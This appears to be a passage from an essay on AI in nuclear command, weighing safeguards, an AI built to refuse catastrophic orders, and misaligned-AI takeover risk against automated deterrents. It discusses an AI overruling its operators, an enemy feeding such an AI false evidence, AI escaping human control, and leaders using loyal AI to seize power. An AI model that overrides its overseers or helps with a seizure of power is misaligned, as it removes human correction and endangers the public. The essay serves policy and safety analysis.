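Torges thinks that no single mistake or illegal order in today's armed forces can cause a catastrophe. This seems too optimistic about nuclear forces, since an American president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. But nuclear states have spent decades working on the problem of a few people controlling overwhelming force, and Torges identifies three kinds of safeguard in their experience that could carry over to military AI.

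| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on the obedient deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Codes and hardened equipment ensure that forces act only on genuine orders | Stops a forged order, but the panicking president's order is genuine |
| Containment | No one part of the network controls too much of the force, and the parts do not all share one weakness | Fewer weapons fly by mistake, though the rival may answer with all of its own |
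| Soundness of command | More than one party must agree, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality | Could stop the panicked order, and a false alarm if there is time |

Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and rogue AI. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and it usually cannot be introduced without their consent. Some may want to be rid of it, because a ruler who fears his own generals would see their independence as the danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace their human staff with AI loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters to seize power.

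Competition makes restraint even harder. Torges thinks states could be forced to match an adversary's automated forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country, because AI is entering nuclear weapons systems before the safeguards are ready. Such a review could find weak codes or a software flaw common to many weapons, but it could not make a leader accept a veto.

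### An AI that may refuse

Designers could try to restore the safeguard by building an AI that refuses catastrophic orders. They might limit its grounds for refusal so that it doesn't question every command. For example, it could refuse a launch order that is plainly illegal or comes without any independent sign of an attack. Unlike a young officer, the AI would have no career to lose by refusing.

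One weakness is that copies of an AI react alike. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that it gets through is 0.9 to the 10th power, or about 35%. If ten copies of one model replace the officers, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing but all the copies react the same way, the chance rises to 90%. Using models from several developers would help to the extent that the models differed.

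An enemy could also exploit the AI's ability to refuse orders by learning when it refuses and feeding it false evidence that a real attack was not happening. Many alignment researchers would be uneasy about an AI that overrules its operators on matters of life and death, because if its judgement were poor, it would be hard to distinguish from a misaligned one. Limiting the AI to refusing orders reduces this danger, since it could not start a war by itself.

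The need for deterrence is a weaker objection to AI that can refuse orders than commanders might think. If the chance of retaliation is 0.5, an AI that refuses one valid order in ten lowers it to 0.45, which is still easily enough to deter an attack. The more serious problem is that the ability to refuse would be a software setting. A government that found it inconvenient could secretly remove it from every weapon at once, which would be easier than getting a thousand officers to ignore their consciences.

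### Whether misaligned AI is the likelier danger

Paul Christiano's guesses from 2023 come closest to comparing the risk from AI takeover with the risk from other causes. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points of this to AI takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. On these figures, perfect alignment would remove slightly more than half of the risk. He warned that the numbers were very imprecise. He has since become more alarmed about misaligned AI, so he might now attribute a larger share of the risk to takeover.

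In the survey that Martin draws on, researchers estimated how likely various scenarios were, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median answer for war was between 10% and 12.5%, about the same as for each of three scenarios in which AI escapes human control. The median total for those three scenarios was 50%. However, the survey defined war as a catastrophe whose immediate cause was deliberate human action. An automated launch after a false alarm doesn't fit that definition well, and some respondents may have counted it under "other" or not thought of it.

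Neither source separately estimates the danger from an obedient AI in charge of a deterrent, and there appears to be no published estimate of it. A rough calculation suggests that it is smaller than the danger from misalignment. If there is a 20% chance that some nuclear state builds such a system in the next thirty years, a 10% chance that it then launches by mistake, and a 30% chance that the resulting war kills a large share of humanity, the overall chance is 0.6%. These inputs are invented, but all three would have to be nearly 50% for the result to reach Christiano's 11%. The wider danger that AI makes war more likely, with people still giving the orders, could plausibly be as large as the danger from misalignment.

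The answer also depends on how fast AI improves. Martin assumes that people will spend years using powerful AI that mostly does what they want, and estimates that automated strategic command is more than five years away. If AI went from useful to superintelligent within months, governments would have little time to build new deterrents, and misalignment would account for more of the total risk.

Progress on alignment could make automated deterrents more common, because governments are reluctant to give weapons to an AI they don't trust. Suppose only one state would risk using an unreliable system, with a 1% yearly chance of a mistaken launch. If better alignment cut that chance to 0.2% for each system but led six states to adopt one, the combined risk would be about 1.2% a year, slightly higher than before. Nobody knows whether governments would respond this way. If they did, the spread of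 these systems would cancel some of the safety gained from better alignment, unless governments also agreed to keep AI away from launch decisions. Such an agreement would also protect them against a misaligned system.
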